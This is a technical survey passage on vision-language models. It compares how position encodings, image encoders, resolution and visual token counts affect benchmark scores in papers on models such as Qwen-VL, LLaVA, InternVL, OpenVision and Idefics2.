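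The position scheme also changed between Qwen releases. Qwen2-VL divided the rotary pairs into three blocks, one per axis, so each axis had a different range of rotation speeds. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) attributes weaker results on long videos to this imbalance, and Qwen3-VL interleaves the axes so that each gets both fast and slow pairs. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of patch size, because the position scheme differs too.

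In *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the position codes while leaving the image input unchanged, to find out whether a model needs the positions of patches relative to each other, relative to the text, or both. Normally each patch has a single set of coordinates, used for its position relative to both text and other patches. A text token can have the same rotation relative to every patch only if the patches have no rotation relative to each other, so removing one kind of information removes the other. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) tries to avoid this by arranging the patches on a ring around the text axis. Liu and colleagues point out that equal distances on a ring don't give equal rotations, because each axis rotates its own pairs of embedding dimensions. They instead let the model use one set of coordinates when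 text attends to the image and another when patches attend to each other.

They first removed position information from released Qwen3-VL models without retraining, then trained new models under each condition. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter size on RefCOCO and two related benchmarks, where the model must draw a box around a described object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% (90% in the strict version) of the total area the two boxes cover.

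| Relative positions kept | Released model, 50% | Released model, 90% | Newly trained, 50% | Newly trained, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.1 | 56.0 | 86.4 | 28.0 |
| Patch to patch only | 87.0 | 55.7 | 86.5 | 29.2 |
| Text to patch only | 16.3 | 0.8 | 85.9 | 23.9 |
| Neither | 16.4 | 0.7 | 86.2 | 26.2 |

Removing patch-to-patch positions from the released model ruined its ability to locate objects. A newly trained model without them did nearly as well as the others at the looser standard, perhaps because its encoder had already put position information into the visual tokens. The collapse therefore shows that the released model relied on these codes, not that the task requires them. Removing the text-to-patch differences barely affected the released model and slightly improved the newly trained one. The new models were much worse than the released ones at drawing precise boxes, so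 the comparison may not carry over to full-scale training.

### Changing positions while the tokens stay fixed

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *V2PE*, offer a way to change the position range with a single number. Their method, variable visual position encoding, keeps one-dimensional positions but advances by less than one for each visual token:

$$p_i = p_{i-1} + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if token } i \text{ is text}\\ \delta & \text{if token } i \text{ is visual}\end{cases}$$

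During training, the software picks δ at random for each image from nine values: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The user can then choose any of them when running the model. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopted the method, and setting δ to 1 restores the ordinary numbering of the previous version. The 1,344 × 896 photograph that gives InternVL3 1,792 visual tokens would span 1,792 positions at δ = 1, 448 at δ = 1/4 and 7 at δ = 1/256. Changing δ therefore changes the position range while the pixels, tiles, visual tokens, sequence length and model weights stay the same. Few other settings allow this, because in an ordinary flattened sequence the position range equals the token count. The control is imperfect, since δ also sets the spacing between neighbouring visual tokens.

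Ge and colleagues used this method to fine-tune InternVL2-2B on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested the fine-tuned model at every value of δ. The standard average covers nine ordinary benchmarks. Long-VQA adds unrelated images to familiar questions to lengthen the input, and in the retrieval task, the model must find an image hidden in a long sequence.

| δ | Standard average | DocVQA | Long-VQA, 16,000 tokens | Long-VQA, 64,000 tokens | Image retrieval, 64,000 tokens |
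|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 84.9 | 62.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 1/4 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 39.7 | 57.6 |
| 1/16 | 72.5 | 84.3 | 62.9 | 42.5 | 65.4 |
| 1/64 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 61.0 | 42.2 | 79.5 |
| 1/256 | 71.6 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 40.3 | 81.5 |

Small position increments help enormously at 64,000 tokens, where ordinary numbering exceeds the positions used in training. A single high-resolution image stays far below that limit, so standard benchmarks are a better guide to that case. On those benchmarks, dividing the position range by 256 lowered scores by about one point on average and by more than three on DocVQA. If distance from the question were the main obstacle to reading documents, bringing the image closer should have raised the DocVQA score. Ge and colleagues suggest that InternVL2 had already adapted to ordinary numbering during earlier training. Another possibility is that such closely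 spaced positions make neighbouring tokens hard to tell apart.

Pooling also shortens the position range, but by discarding tokens. On image retrieval, accuracy fell quickly once pooling left fewer than 16 visual tokens, while V2PE, which keeps every token, stayed stable.

Outside tests of V2PE have been less favourable. *MMLongBench* (2025) ran the version trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and found it very sensitive to δ and overfitted to the kind of retrieval tasks it was trained on. When *MODIX* (2026) applied V2PE to the larger InternVL3.5-8B, one score fell from 89.70 to 89.27 and another rose from 59.00 to 59.12.

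Token pruning, which drops some visual tokens to save computation, allows another test at a fixed token count. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the FastV method to cut LLaVA-1.5-7B from 576 visual tokens to 128, then either renumbers the remaining tokens consecutively or keeps their original position numbers, gaps included. Renumbering brings the image closer to the question but erases the record of where each token came from. It averaged 44.1, against 46.3 with the original numbers. On RefCOCO the scores were 1.0 and 7.1, compared with 55.0 for the unpruned model, so keeping the original numbers recovered only a small part of the score lost to pruning.

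## What else changes when an ablation swaps the image encoder

Swapping the image encoder changes the position codes and much else. Developers usually take an encoder ready-made, with its own parameter count, input size, patch size, pretraining images and training objective, so they can't choose, for example, OpenAI's architecture with Google's training data. A table that ranks encoders by benchmark score therefore compares all these properties at once. To learn the effect of one property, a reader has to find two rows that differ in little else.

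### LLaVA's encoder table

In May 2024, LLaVA's developers published scores for six encoder settings. For the baseline, they joined CLIP to the language model Vicuna-7B and trained the full model. They averaged scores across nine benchmarks, including ChartQA (questions about charts), DocVQA and LLaVA-W (open-ended conversation about images).

| Encoder | Parameters | Input side, pixels | Tokens per view | Pretraining pairs | ChartQA | DocVQA | LLaVA-W | Average |
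|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 0.3 billion | 224 | 256 | 0.4 billion | 60.3 | 62.2 | 71.7 | 63.4 |
| CLIP-L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 576 | 0.4 billion | 65.2 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| EVA-02-E | 4.7 billion | 224 | 256 | 2 billion | 42.4 | 65.4 | 73.9 | 61.0 |
| EVA-8B | 8 billion | 224 | 256 | 2 billion | 56.0 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 63.3 |
| EVA-8B | 8 billion | 448 | 1,024 | 2 billion | 59.7 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
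| SO400M | 0.4 billion | 384 | 729 | 10 billion | 62.7 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 66.4 |

The developers concluded that resolution, token count and pretraining data matter more than the encoder's size. The next table shows what we can infer about this from the most useful pairs of rows.

| Pair | Held constant | Changed | ChartQA | DocVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, 224 to 336 | Size, pretraining images | Input size, tokens, source detail, extra pretraining at 336 | +4.9 | +12.3 | +1.9 |
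| EVA-8B, 224 to 448 | Size, pretraining images | Input size, tokens, source detail, checkpoint | +3.7 | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| CLIP-L to EVA-8B, both at 224 | Input size, tokens | Size, pretraining images, training length | −4.3 | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| EVA-02-E to EVA-8B, both at 224 | Input size, tokens, number of pretraining pairs | Size, sources of the pretraining images | +13.6 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| CLIP-L at 336 to SO400M | Size, roughly | Input size, tokens, source detail, pretraining | −2.5 | −2.0 | +1.1 |

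The amount of source detail also changes in the first two pairs, because a larger encoder input makes the AnyRes canvas larger. A two-by-two grid measures 448 pixels on a side with 224-pixel tiles and 672 pixels with 336-pixel tiles.

The CLIP-L pair best supports the post's claim. A larger input raised DocVQA by 12.3 points with the encoder's size unchanged, although MME, MMMU and ScienceQA, which depend less on reading small text, each fell by about one point. The comparison of CLIP-L with EVA-8B at 224 pixels is weaker evidence. An encoder 27 times as large left the average unchanged, but EVA-8B was also trained on different images and on fewer of them in total (9 billion samples, counting repeats, against 13 billion), which may have offset a benefit from its size.

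The EVA-8B pair supports the claim less well. Quadrupling its tokens raised the DocVQA score by 3.5 points, while replacing CLIP-L with EVA-8B at a fixed token count raised it by 4.1. No pair in the table changes size alone, so the claim rests on comparing a large resolution effect within one encoder family with a small difference between families.

SO400M has the highest average, but almost everything else changed along with the encoder. Its lead over CLIP-L at 336 pixels comes entirely from LLaVA-W, where it scored 13.2 points higher. Over the other eight benchmarks, CLIP-L averages 64.4 and SO400M 64.0. SO400M also scored lower on both ChartQA and DocVQA, even though its larger input and longer sequence should help with reading.

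The table's six rows cannot be used to separate the effect of resolution from that of token count, because every encoder uses 14-pixel patches and so the input size fixes the number of tokens. The post's other experiments, with grids and token caps, vary the two separately.

### The same reading applied to Baichuan-Omni, MM1 and Prismatic VLMs

Five months later, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Baichuan-Omni Technical Report*, reached a similar conclusion. They tested 14 encoders under the same training conditions and reported results for seven. They gave the range of token counts, 256 to 1,024, but not the count for each encoder. That range is consistent with 14-pixel patches throughout, and the token column below is calculated on that assumption.

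| Encoder | Parameters | Input side, pixels | Tokens | Reading text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO400M | 428 million | 384 | 729 | 44.67 | 43.80 |
| CLIP-L | 304 million | 336 | 576 | 30.19 | 39.51 |
| DFN ViT-H | 631 million | 378 | 729 | 29.05 | 39.14 |
| InternViT-6B | 5.9 billion | 224 | 256 | 14.17 | 29.99 |
| InternViT-6B, version 1.5 | 5.5 billion | 448 | 1,024 | 17.49 | 32.80 |
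| EVA-CLIP-8B | 7.5 billion | 224 | 256 | 28.86 | 41.51 |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 7.5 billion | 448 | 1,024 | 32.66 | 41.86 |

Li and colleagues cite the EVA and InternViT pairs as evidence that resolution helps. The InternViT pair compares two versions of the encoder with different parameter counts. The EVA pair is a cleaner comparison, but its average score rose by only 0.35, and its chart and video scores fell. Those drops mean little. Every chart and video score in the report is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test has about 32 questions, so each drop would be a single question.

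Comparing SO400M with Apple's DFN encoder is more informative because they have the same calculated token count and almost the same input size. SO400M scored 15.6 points higher on reading text, with a third fewer parameters. Pretraining is the obvious candidate to explain the gap. CLIP-L also had a slightly higher average score than DFN, with 153 fewer tokens.

Other ablations in the report change the token count, but their row labels don't mention it. For video, the researchers compare a fixed 384-pixel input, which gives 45 tokens, with AnyRes, which gives between 182 and 546. The average over three benchmarks rises from 50.1 to 59.2 with AnyRes, but AnyRes also uses at least four times as many tokens. For still images, AnyRes raised the InfographicVQA score from 47.54 to 62.80 and the TextVQA score from 66.48 to 69.13, while adding tiles, a thumbnail and extra source detail at the same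 time.

The comparison of connectors is partly token-matched. A plain two-layer network, which keeps all 729 tokens, learned to read Chinese text best, followed in order by average pooling, joining neighbouring vectors, and a convolutional design called C-abs. The last three each leave 182 tokens, so token count could explain the plain network's lead over them but not their ranking. The final model uses average pooling because tiling would otherwise make the sequence too long.

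*MM1* (2024), the predecessor of MM1.5, ranks image resolution as having the largest effect, followed by the encoder's size and the make-up of its training data. In the experiments behind this ranking, which used a language model of 2.9 billion parameters, encoders trained to match images with text also tended to do better than encoders trained to reconstruct images. Whether the resolution effect includes an effect of token count depends on whether the connector keeps the number of tokens fixed as the input grows. The abstract lists the encoder, resolution and token count together as having substantial impact and calls the connector's design comparatively negligible. A further experiment compared connectors at two resolutions and two token counts, which makes it possible to separate the effects of resolution and token count.

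*Prismatic VLMs* (2024) argues that earlier work had explored only a small part of the possible designs, and it organises its experiments along four axes: the training procedure, image processing together with the pretrained encoder, the language model, and the amount of training. The second axis is a reasonable grouping for someone building a model, but a finding on it may concern either how the software resizes an image or which encoder receives it, so the settings of each run matter more than its axis.

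### Six encoders with the same number of tokens

A comparison in *OpenVision* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) holds many more variables constant. *OpenVision* compares a family of encoders, trained from scratch on public data, with existing ones. Six of the encoders share the "Large" design with 14-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input, so each produces 256 tokens per view. All six fed the language model Llama-3-8B.

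The researchers used two training recipes. The first is based on LLaVA-1.5, freezes the encoder and gives it a single view of each image. The second, Open-LLaVA-Next, also trains the encoder, adds tiles and uses about a million training examples. In the table, ImageNet accuracy measures how well an encoder classifies photographs without training specifically for that task, and OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images.

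| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | OCRBench, frozen encoder and one view | OCRBench, trained encoder and tiles | ChartQA, trained encoder and tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5 | 177 | 459 | 60.7 |
| LAION-2B CLIP | 75.3 | 165 | 396 | 50.8 |
| DataComp-1B CLIP | 79.2 | 131 | 373 | 48.5 |
| DFN-2B CLIP | 81.4 | 246 | 303 | 42.7 |
| MetaCLIP-5B | 79.2 | 313 | 493 | 62.9 |
| OpenVision | 78.4 | 315 | 503 | 61.5 |

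ChartQA scores differ by 20 points among encoders with equal input sizes, patch sizes and token counts. Replacing the 224-pixel version of OpenAI's encoder with the 336-pixel one raised ChartQA by 9.3 points under the same recipe. If an ablation swaps encoders and also raises the resolution, the swap could therefore account for most of the gain or loss.

The ranking of encoders also depends on the training recipe. DFN's encoder comes third on OCRBench when frozen and last when trained with tiles, even though it classifies photographs best. The two recipes differ in tiling, training data and whether the encoder is trained, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the drop.

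Even when token counts are equal, swapping the image encoder can change several aspects of pretraining at once. Li and colleagues tested some of these separately in their own model. Removing caption generation from the training lowered most scores, as did replacing synthetic captions with the original web captions.

### When resolution changes along with training

*OpenVision* also includes a resolution table, which takes more care to interpret. Li and colleagues trained their encoder in three stages, with 12.8 billion image–text pairs at 84 pixels, about a billion more at 224 and 256 million more at 336. They then built a vision-language model on the encoder from the end of each stage. Across the three stages, the ChartQA score went from 63.1 to 61.5 to 68.0, and the OCRBench score from 508 to 503 to 547. The 336-pixel encoder finished training at a higher resolution than the 84-pixel one,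 but it was also trained on 1.28 billion more pairs.

Even the input size in this table is uncertain. The researchers say that the models built on these encoders "use the same native resolution", which has two readings. If each model uses the size at which its encoder finished training, a view has 36 tokens in the 84-pixel row and 576 in the 336-pixel row. If all the models use one common size, the token count never changes and the table compares only the encoders' pretraining. The ChartQA scores seem inconsistent with the first reading, because a two-by-two grid of 84-pixel tiles would leave a chart at most 168 pixels wide, yet the 84-pixel encoder beat the 224-pixel one.

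Another experiment in the paper shows how much training alone can change scores. Every encoder finished at 336 pixels, but the number of pairs seen at 224 and 336 varied. OCRBench scores ranged from 513 to 554, a spread of 41 points, compared with a 44-point difference between the 224 and 336 stages. On ChartQA, the spread was 2.5 points, compared with 6.5 between the stages. Extra training could plausibly account for most of the apparent resolution effect on OCRBench, but not on ChartQA.

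A test with a 150-million-parameter language model comes closer to isolating the effect of input resolution. It kept the starting encoder and the training data the same while increasing the input from 384 to 768 pixels. ChartQA scores rose from 31.3 to 44.7 and TextVQA scores from 36.3 to 40.6. However, the encoder uses 16-pixel patches, so the number of patches also rose, from 576 to 2,304, and the test can't separate the effect of resolution from that of token count.

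The researchers weakened that link by changing the patch size. They trained pairs of encoders that differed only in patch size (16 or 8 pixels). The input size was apparently 384 pixels, since the base-size model's scores match its 384-pixel row elsewhere in the paper. Halving the patch size quadruples the token count without adding pixels. The next table compares that change with an ordinary increase in input size for the same base-size encoder, both with the frozen-encoder recipe.

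| Change | Tokens | TextVQA | ChartQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 to 384 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 196 to 576 | +3.8 | +2.7 | +31 |
| 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches at 384 pixels | 576 to 2,304 | +3.3 | +2.7 | +52 |

Smaller patches improved TextVQA and ChartQA results about as much as the larger input did, without adding any information from the image. Some of the gains attributed to resolution in other tables may therefore come from dividing the image more finely. The patch experiment is also confounded, because smaller patches increase the encoder's computation, reduce the area each vector describes, and raised the token count by a larger factor than the larger input did. Still, it shows that a gain from a larger input is weak evidence that the model had lacked detail from the source image.

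### Pixtral's encoder against tiles

Some teams train a new encoder to change how the model handles resolution. *Pixtral 12B* (2024) describes one from Mistral AI, a native-resolution encoder with 400 million parameters, 16-pixel patches and two-dimensional rotary position embeddings. The team tested it against CLIPA, an encoder trained on 224-pixel square images, in short training runs that started from the same 12-billion-parameter language model.

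One CLIPA setup shrank the entire image to 224 × 224 pixels, and the other cut it into 25 crops totaling 1,120 × 1,120 pixels. Pixtral's encoder received images of up to 1,024 pixels per side. It did substantially better than CLIPA on charts and documents and about equally well on VQAv2, a set of questions about ordinary photographs.

When CLIPA received a single shrunken view, Pixtral's encoder had up to 21 times as many pixels, so its advantage on documents is weak evidence about its design. The comparison with the 25-crop version is much fairer. A full 1,024-pixel square gives Pixtral 4,096 patches, while 25 crops would give CLIPA 6,400 tokens with 14-pixel patches or 4,900 with 16-pixel ones, assuming no token reduction. On that assumption, CLIPA had more pixels and more tokens but still performed worse, so a shortage of either can't explain the result.

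That leaves several possible explanations. Pixtral's encoder differs from CLIPA in its pretraining, internal layers and position codes. It also adds a marker after each row of patches and lets every patch attend to the whole image instead of a single crop. The team credits the encoder's ability to handle images of different sizes and proportions. To test that, they would have had to run Pixtral's encoder on 25 crops as well.

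### Reading one address with two encoders

Santillana (2026), in *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, a small preprint from August, tries to rule out pixels and tokens as the explanation for a much larger gap. Santillana built a Spanish-language model for reading screenshots of security software. In one test, the model had to copy an eight-character memory address from a 1,024 × 768 pixel image. With SO400M as its encoder, it never got an address right, and cutting the image into two-by-two tiles didn't help. With the encoder from Qwen2-VL-2B, it copied 81% of the addresses exactly.

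Santillana counts 2,916 visual tokens for the tiled version and 999 for the Qwen encoder, so each token covers 270 pixels of the original image with tiling and 787 with Qwen. Qwen did far better despite this coarser division. Santillana argues that neither more tokens nor more pixels per letter can explain its better reading, and that the difference lies in how the encoder learned.

But the two token counts seem to come from different stages of the model. Four SO400M tiles produce 4 × 729 = 2,916 patches. The tiled version then merges patches, and its connector takes vectors four times as long as before, which implies that the language model receives about 729 tokens. Qwen's 999 is a count after merging. The table presents the two counts as comparable.

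| Version | Pixels encoded | Patches | Tokens after merging | Addresses copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO400M, one view | 147,456 | 729 | 729 (no merging) | 0.00 |
| SO400M, two-by-two tiles | 589,824 | 2,916 | about 729 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-VL encoder | 783,216 | 3,996 | 999 | 0.81 |

By this count, the Qwen encoder has the most pixels, patches and tokens as well as the best score, so the address test alone doesn't rule out a simple threshold. The threshold would have to be steep, because quadrupling the pixels with SO400M didn't help, while the Qwen encoder reached 81% with a third more pixels than that.

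The other items Santillana tested provide better evidence. On images of a monitoring dashboard, the Qwen encoder receives several times as many pixels as SO400M and produces 1,196 tokens to SO400M's 729. It raised accuracy on the number of events from 0.14 to 0.95 but lowered accuracy on the number of alerts, in the same panel, from 0.42 to 0.17. Since the pixel and token increases were the same for both items, neither increase alone can predict which encoder will score higher.

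Source detail is still necessary. Qwen2-VL-7B, a complete model that Santillana ran without further training, copied 93% of the addresses from the original images and 3% after he shrank them to 384 × 384. But detail in the encoder's output isn't enough. A simple classifier trained on SO400M's output identified 61% of the address characters from a single view and 86% from tiles. If errors are independent, 86% per character should give about 30% of eight-character addresses fully correct, but the tiled model got none right. The tiled model had no thumbnail, its tiles all reused the same position codes, and its connector had started again from random values with a shorter first round of training than the Qwen version got. Any of these could have kept the language model from using the detail in the encoder's output.

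Santillana cautions that the result comes from one training run on synthetic images with a single font, in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. He attributes the gain to the new encoder, its image processing and its token count together. A later version of the system keeps the Qwen encoder but replaces the pretrained layer that merges its patches, and its score on the address falls back to 0.00. Santillana attributes the drop to the missing layer, but that explanation is confounded by image size, because this version also shrinks each image to about 154,000 pixels and 180 tokens, less than a fifth of what the successful version received.

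## Comparisons that hold the token count fixed while resolution changes

Raising the resolution while keeping the number of visual tokens the same, or nearly so, tests whether extra pixels help on their own more directly than swapping encoders, which changes too much else. *VILA* (2023), a study of training choices from NVIDIA, has a section titled "Image resolution matters, not #tokens". In 2024 LLaVA's developers similarly advised raising the resolution before the token count. Yet in their own experiment the DocVQA score fell slightly when resolution rose under a fixed token cap, and rose by six points when they doubled the cap.

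### VILA's three settings

The VILA comparison consists of three models that differ in input size and in the number of tokens the language model receives.

| Input side, pixels | Patches | Visual tokens | OKVQA | TextVQA | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 256 | 256 | 49.9 | 41.6 | 116.0 |
| 336 | 576 | 144 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 115.7 |
| 336 | 576 | 576 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 117.7 |

Two of the models keep one token per patch. The 144-token model concatenates the vectors of each 2 × 2 block of patches and combines them into one token with a linear layer. It received 44% fewer tokens than the 224-pixel model but scored 4.0 points higher on TextVQA, so a longer sequence can't explain its advantage.

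The scores also limit what an unreported model with a 336-pixel input and 256 tokens could have scored on TextVQA. If additional tokens never hurt, it would score between 45.6 and 49.8. Moving from 224 to 336 pixels at 256 tokens would then add 4.0 to 8.2 points, and going from 256 to 576 tokens at 336 pixels would add at most 4.2. This supports an effect of resolution, but not the claim that token count doesn't matter. At 336 pixels, cutting the tokens from 576 to 144 lowered the score by 4.2 points (given as 3 in the paper's text), about as much as the 144-token model gained over the 224-pixel one.

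Scores on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, barely changed, and the caption scores changed by at most two points. These tests seem to need little fine detail, so their results aren't useful for deciding which variable matters more.

Source detail may not explain the whole gain on TextVQA. The encoder also processed 576 patches instead of 256, and the patch-size experiment in *OpenVision* suggests that dividing a picture more finely can raise scores without any new detail. The encoder's weights probably changed too, though the VILA paper doesn't say whether the team switched to CLIP's separate 336-pixel checkpoint, as LLaVA's developers did. *ConvLLaVA* (Ge, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the CLIP encoder in its 336-pixel baseline as pretrained at that size. If VILA used the same checkpoint, both of its 336-pixel models had an encoder with more training than the 224-pixel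 model's.

One more model would have settled much of this. The team could have shrunk each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it to 336 and fed it to the 336-pixel encoder. That model would have had the same checkpoint, patch size, token count and position encodings as the best model, and differed only in how much detail its source images contained.

### LLaVA's grids under a fixed token cap

The earlier training times for LLaVA's tile grids and token caps come from runs that also produced benchmark scores. The last column shows SynDOG, a text-reading test with scores in the hundreds.

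| Largest grid | Token cap | Training time | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | SynDOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3,645 | 6 h 30 min | 49.2 | 58.8 | 25.7 | 425.7 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,645 | 7 h 30 min | 49.4 | 58.1 | 26.0 | 433.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 3,645 | 7 h 50 min | 49.6 | 57.6 | 26.9 | 435.6 |
| 6 × 6 | 3,645 | 8 h 5 min | 50.1 | 56.7 | 27.1 | 437.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 7,290 | 11 h 14 min | 55.8 | 62.7 | 26.7 | 438.9 |
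| 6 × 6 | 12,393 | 13 h 10 min | 56.1 | 62.2 | 27.1 | 443.5 |

For a large square image, the four models capped at 3,645 tokens come close to a token-matched comparison. A full 2 × 2 grid measures 768 × 768 pixels and gives 54 × 54 tile tokens, plus 729 for the thumbnail. A full 6 × 6 grid measures 2,304 × 2,304 pixels, but the cap leaves about 98 tokens for each of its 37 views (36 tiles and the thumbnail), so the tiles give roughly 60 × 60 tokens. Each token covers about the same share of the page in both grids, while the larger grid has nine times as many pixels. The thumbnail drops from 729 tokens to about 98, which may account for some of the loss on DocVQA.

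Those extra pixels raised ChartQA by 0.9 points and lowered DocVQA by 2.1. Doubling the cap at the same grid then raised ChartQA by 5.7 points and DocVQA by 6.0. Raising the cap again, to 12,393, changed little.

The developers still recommend raising resolution first, because the larger grid added about half as much training time as doubling the cap and helped more on other benchmarks. It gained 1.4 points on InfoVQA and 11.5 on SynDOG, while doubling the cap changed those scores by −0.4 and +1.7. Whether the advice is sound depends on the task, because the higher cap brought larger gains on ChartQA and DocVQA, both in total and per hour of training. The SynDOG gain is also uncertain, because another table in the post lists 418.5 instead of 425.7 for what appears to be the same 2 × 2 model.

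The developers compared the 2 × 2 grid at 3,645 tokens with the 6 × 6 grid at 7,290 to check that their scheme also works with larger language models. DocVQA scores rose by between 1.5 and 3.9 points at all five model sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, every model larger than 0.5 billion parameters lost at least a point. The grid and the token cap changed together, so these runs don't show whether a larger language model could make better use of the extra pixels at a fixed cap.

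Matching token counts requires reducing them, and in LLaVA's experiments the reduction method mattered more than the grid. The experiments compared bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of the nearest vectors) with average pooling (a plain average over a block). The developers applied each method to either the encoder's output or the connector's output.

| Reduction method | Place | ChartQA, 4 × 4 grid, 3,645 tokens | DocVQA, 4 × 4 grid, 3,645 tokens | ChartQA, 6 × 6 grid, 7,290 tokens | DocVQA, 6 × 6 grid, 7,290 tokens |
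|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | After connector | 49.4 | 58.1 | 55.8 | 62.7 |
| Interpolation | Before connector | 45.4 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| Average pooling | After connector | 47.3 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| Average pooling | Before connector | 43.4 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

At the same grid and cap, interpolating before the connector instead of after it lowered the DocVQA score by 8.1 points, almost four times the effect of going from a 2 × 2 to a 6 × 6 grid. The order matters because the connector isn't linear. Between its two layers, it replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose two neighbouring vectors have the values 2 and −2 at this step. Averaging them first gives 0, while replacing the negative value first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. This explains why the two orders can give different results, but not why the difference is so large.

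No order or method scored best in every comparison. In separate runs that halved each side of every token grid, interpolation after the connector scored 42.7 on ChartQA and average pooling after it scored 51.6, the reverse of their ranking in the table. In another set of runs, which kept a quarter of the tokens, the order changed scores by less than two points on either benchmark.

Those quarter-size runs also show that the effect of the grid depends on the cap. With a cap of 915 tokens, the 2 × 2 model's DocVQA score fell from 58.8 to 46.9, while its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, fell only from 85.4 to 85.0. Enlarging the grid to 6 × 6 under that cap lowered the DocVQA score by another 5.1 points with pooling before the connector and by 2.9 with pooling after it. When few tokens are available, each one already has to represent a large part of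 the page, and finer input gives the pooling step more to discard.

VILA's gain and LLaVA's loss are compatible because the two experiments started from different resolutions and combined neighbouring vectors differently. VILA started from a 224-pixel image, in which much of the writing in a photograph is illegible, while LLaVA started from a 768-pixel canvas. VILA also trained a layer to combine the vectors, whereas LLaVA averaged them by a fixed rule.

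### More pixels through the same number of tokens

Learned reduction can go much further than a factor of four. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon et al., 2024) describes the experiments behind Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used a Perceiver resampler, a small transformer with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query attends to all the encoder's output vectors and returns one token, so 64 queries always give 64 tokens.

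Replacing the plain connector with the resampler cut the number of tokens from 729 to 64 and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 60.3. Laurençon and colleagues conclude that learned pooling improves both efficiency and performance. But they froze the encoder and language model for this comparison, so only the new components were trained, and the resampler added more trainable parameters than the plain connector. They suggest, when discussing a different comparison in the same table, that having few trainable parameters limits frozen models. The evaluation also placed four worked examples before each question. If each example had one image, the language model would have received 5 × 729 = 3,645 visual tokens with the plain connector and 320 with the resampler, which may have favoured the resampler.

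Comparing 64 with 128 queries is cleaner because both models have a resampler. The average score was 71.7 with 64 tokens and 71.2 with 128. Laurençon and colleagues note that other researchers, including the MM1 team, had found that more tokens were better, and suggest that much longer training might reveal a benefit.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Capability in Token Space*, propose a formula for the effect of token count. They start from the distance between a model's internal states for two inputs that differ in n visual tokens, on the assumption that a model answers better when it can tell inputs apart. Under certain conditions, their formula for performance simplifies to

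$$S(n) \approx c\left[\frac{n(n+r)}{1+r}\right]^{\beta/2},$$

where r is the token count at which one kind of growth gives way to another, and c and β are constants. Performance grows roughly as n to the power β/2 when n is far below r, and as n to the power β when it is far above. Li and colleagues report that benchmark results follow the predicted relationship. If β is positive, however, the formula has no ceiling, and it is hard to reconcile with Idefics2's flat result or with LLaVA's DocVQA score, which stopped rising after 7,290 tokens. The formula also has no separate term for resolution.

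Idefics2's resampler fixes the token count, so the model can take in larger images without using more tokens. In one test, Laurençon and colleagues split each image into four crops plus the original, for 320 tokens in total, and then raised the resolution of all five views. The TextVQA score rose from 73.0 to 73.6, and the DocVQA score fell from 72.9 to 72.7. They raised the resolution only at evaluation, so the model had not adapted to it through training.

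*ConvLLaVA* provides a comparison in which models were trained at each resolution. Its encoder, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network that processes an image in stages, halving the height and width of its grid between stages. With the usual four stages, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Ge and colleagues added a fifth stage, so each token covers 64 × 64 pixels. A 768-pixel image with four stages and a 1,536-pixel image with five therefore both give 24 × 24 = 576 tokens.

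| Stages | Input side, pixels | Visual tokens | SEEDBench | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 768 | 144 | 67.7 | 54.7 | 31.1 |
| Five | 1,024 | 256 | 68.3 | 59.4 | 35.8 |
| Four | 768 | 576 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 40.2 |
| Five | 1,536 | 576 | 69.1 | 60.7 | 42.5 |

(The TextVQA and DocVQA scores for the four-stage model come from adding the improvements that Ge and colleagues report to their earlier results with a frozen encoder.)

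Ge and colleagues emphasise that higher resolution scores better at an equal token count. On DocVQA that gain was 2.3 points, but quadrupling the token count at 768 pixels raised the score by 9.1 points. On SEEDBench, a general test of image understanding, the corresponding gains were 0.5 and 0.9 points. How much of the total gain is attributed to each variable depends on which is changed first, and the missing combination, 1,536 pixels with 144 tokens, might have given a different split.

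The fifth stage also adds six layers, and in the first round of training these layers and the connector learn from a different set of captions. Extra layers would normally help, so they are an unlikely cause of the 9.1-point loss. The 2.3-point gain may understate the value of resolution, because the encoder originally learned from images of 256 and 320 pixels and had much further to adapt at 1,536. More training data offset the loss from having few tokens, raising the 144-token model's DocVQA score from 31.1 to 44.8, higher than the 576-token models in the table.

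### Larger images without more detail

LLaVA's developers saw no overall improvement when they enlarged images to a minimum length on the longer side, though scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

| Largest grid | Token cap | Minimum long side, pixels | ChartQA | DocVQA | InfoVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
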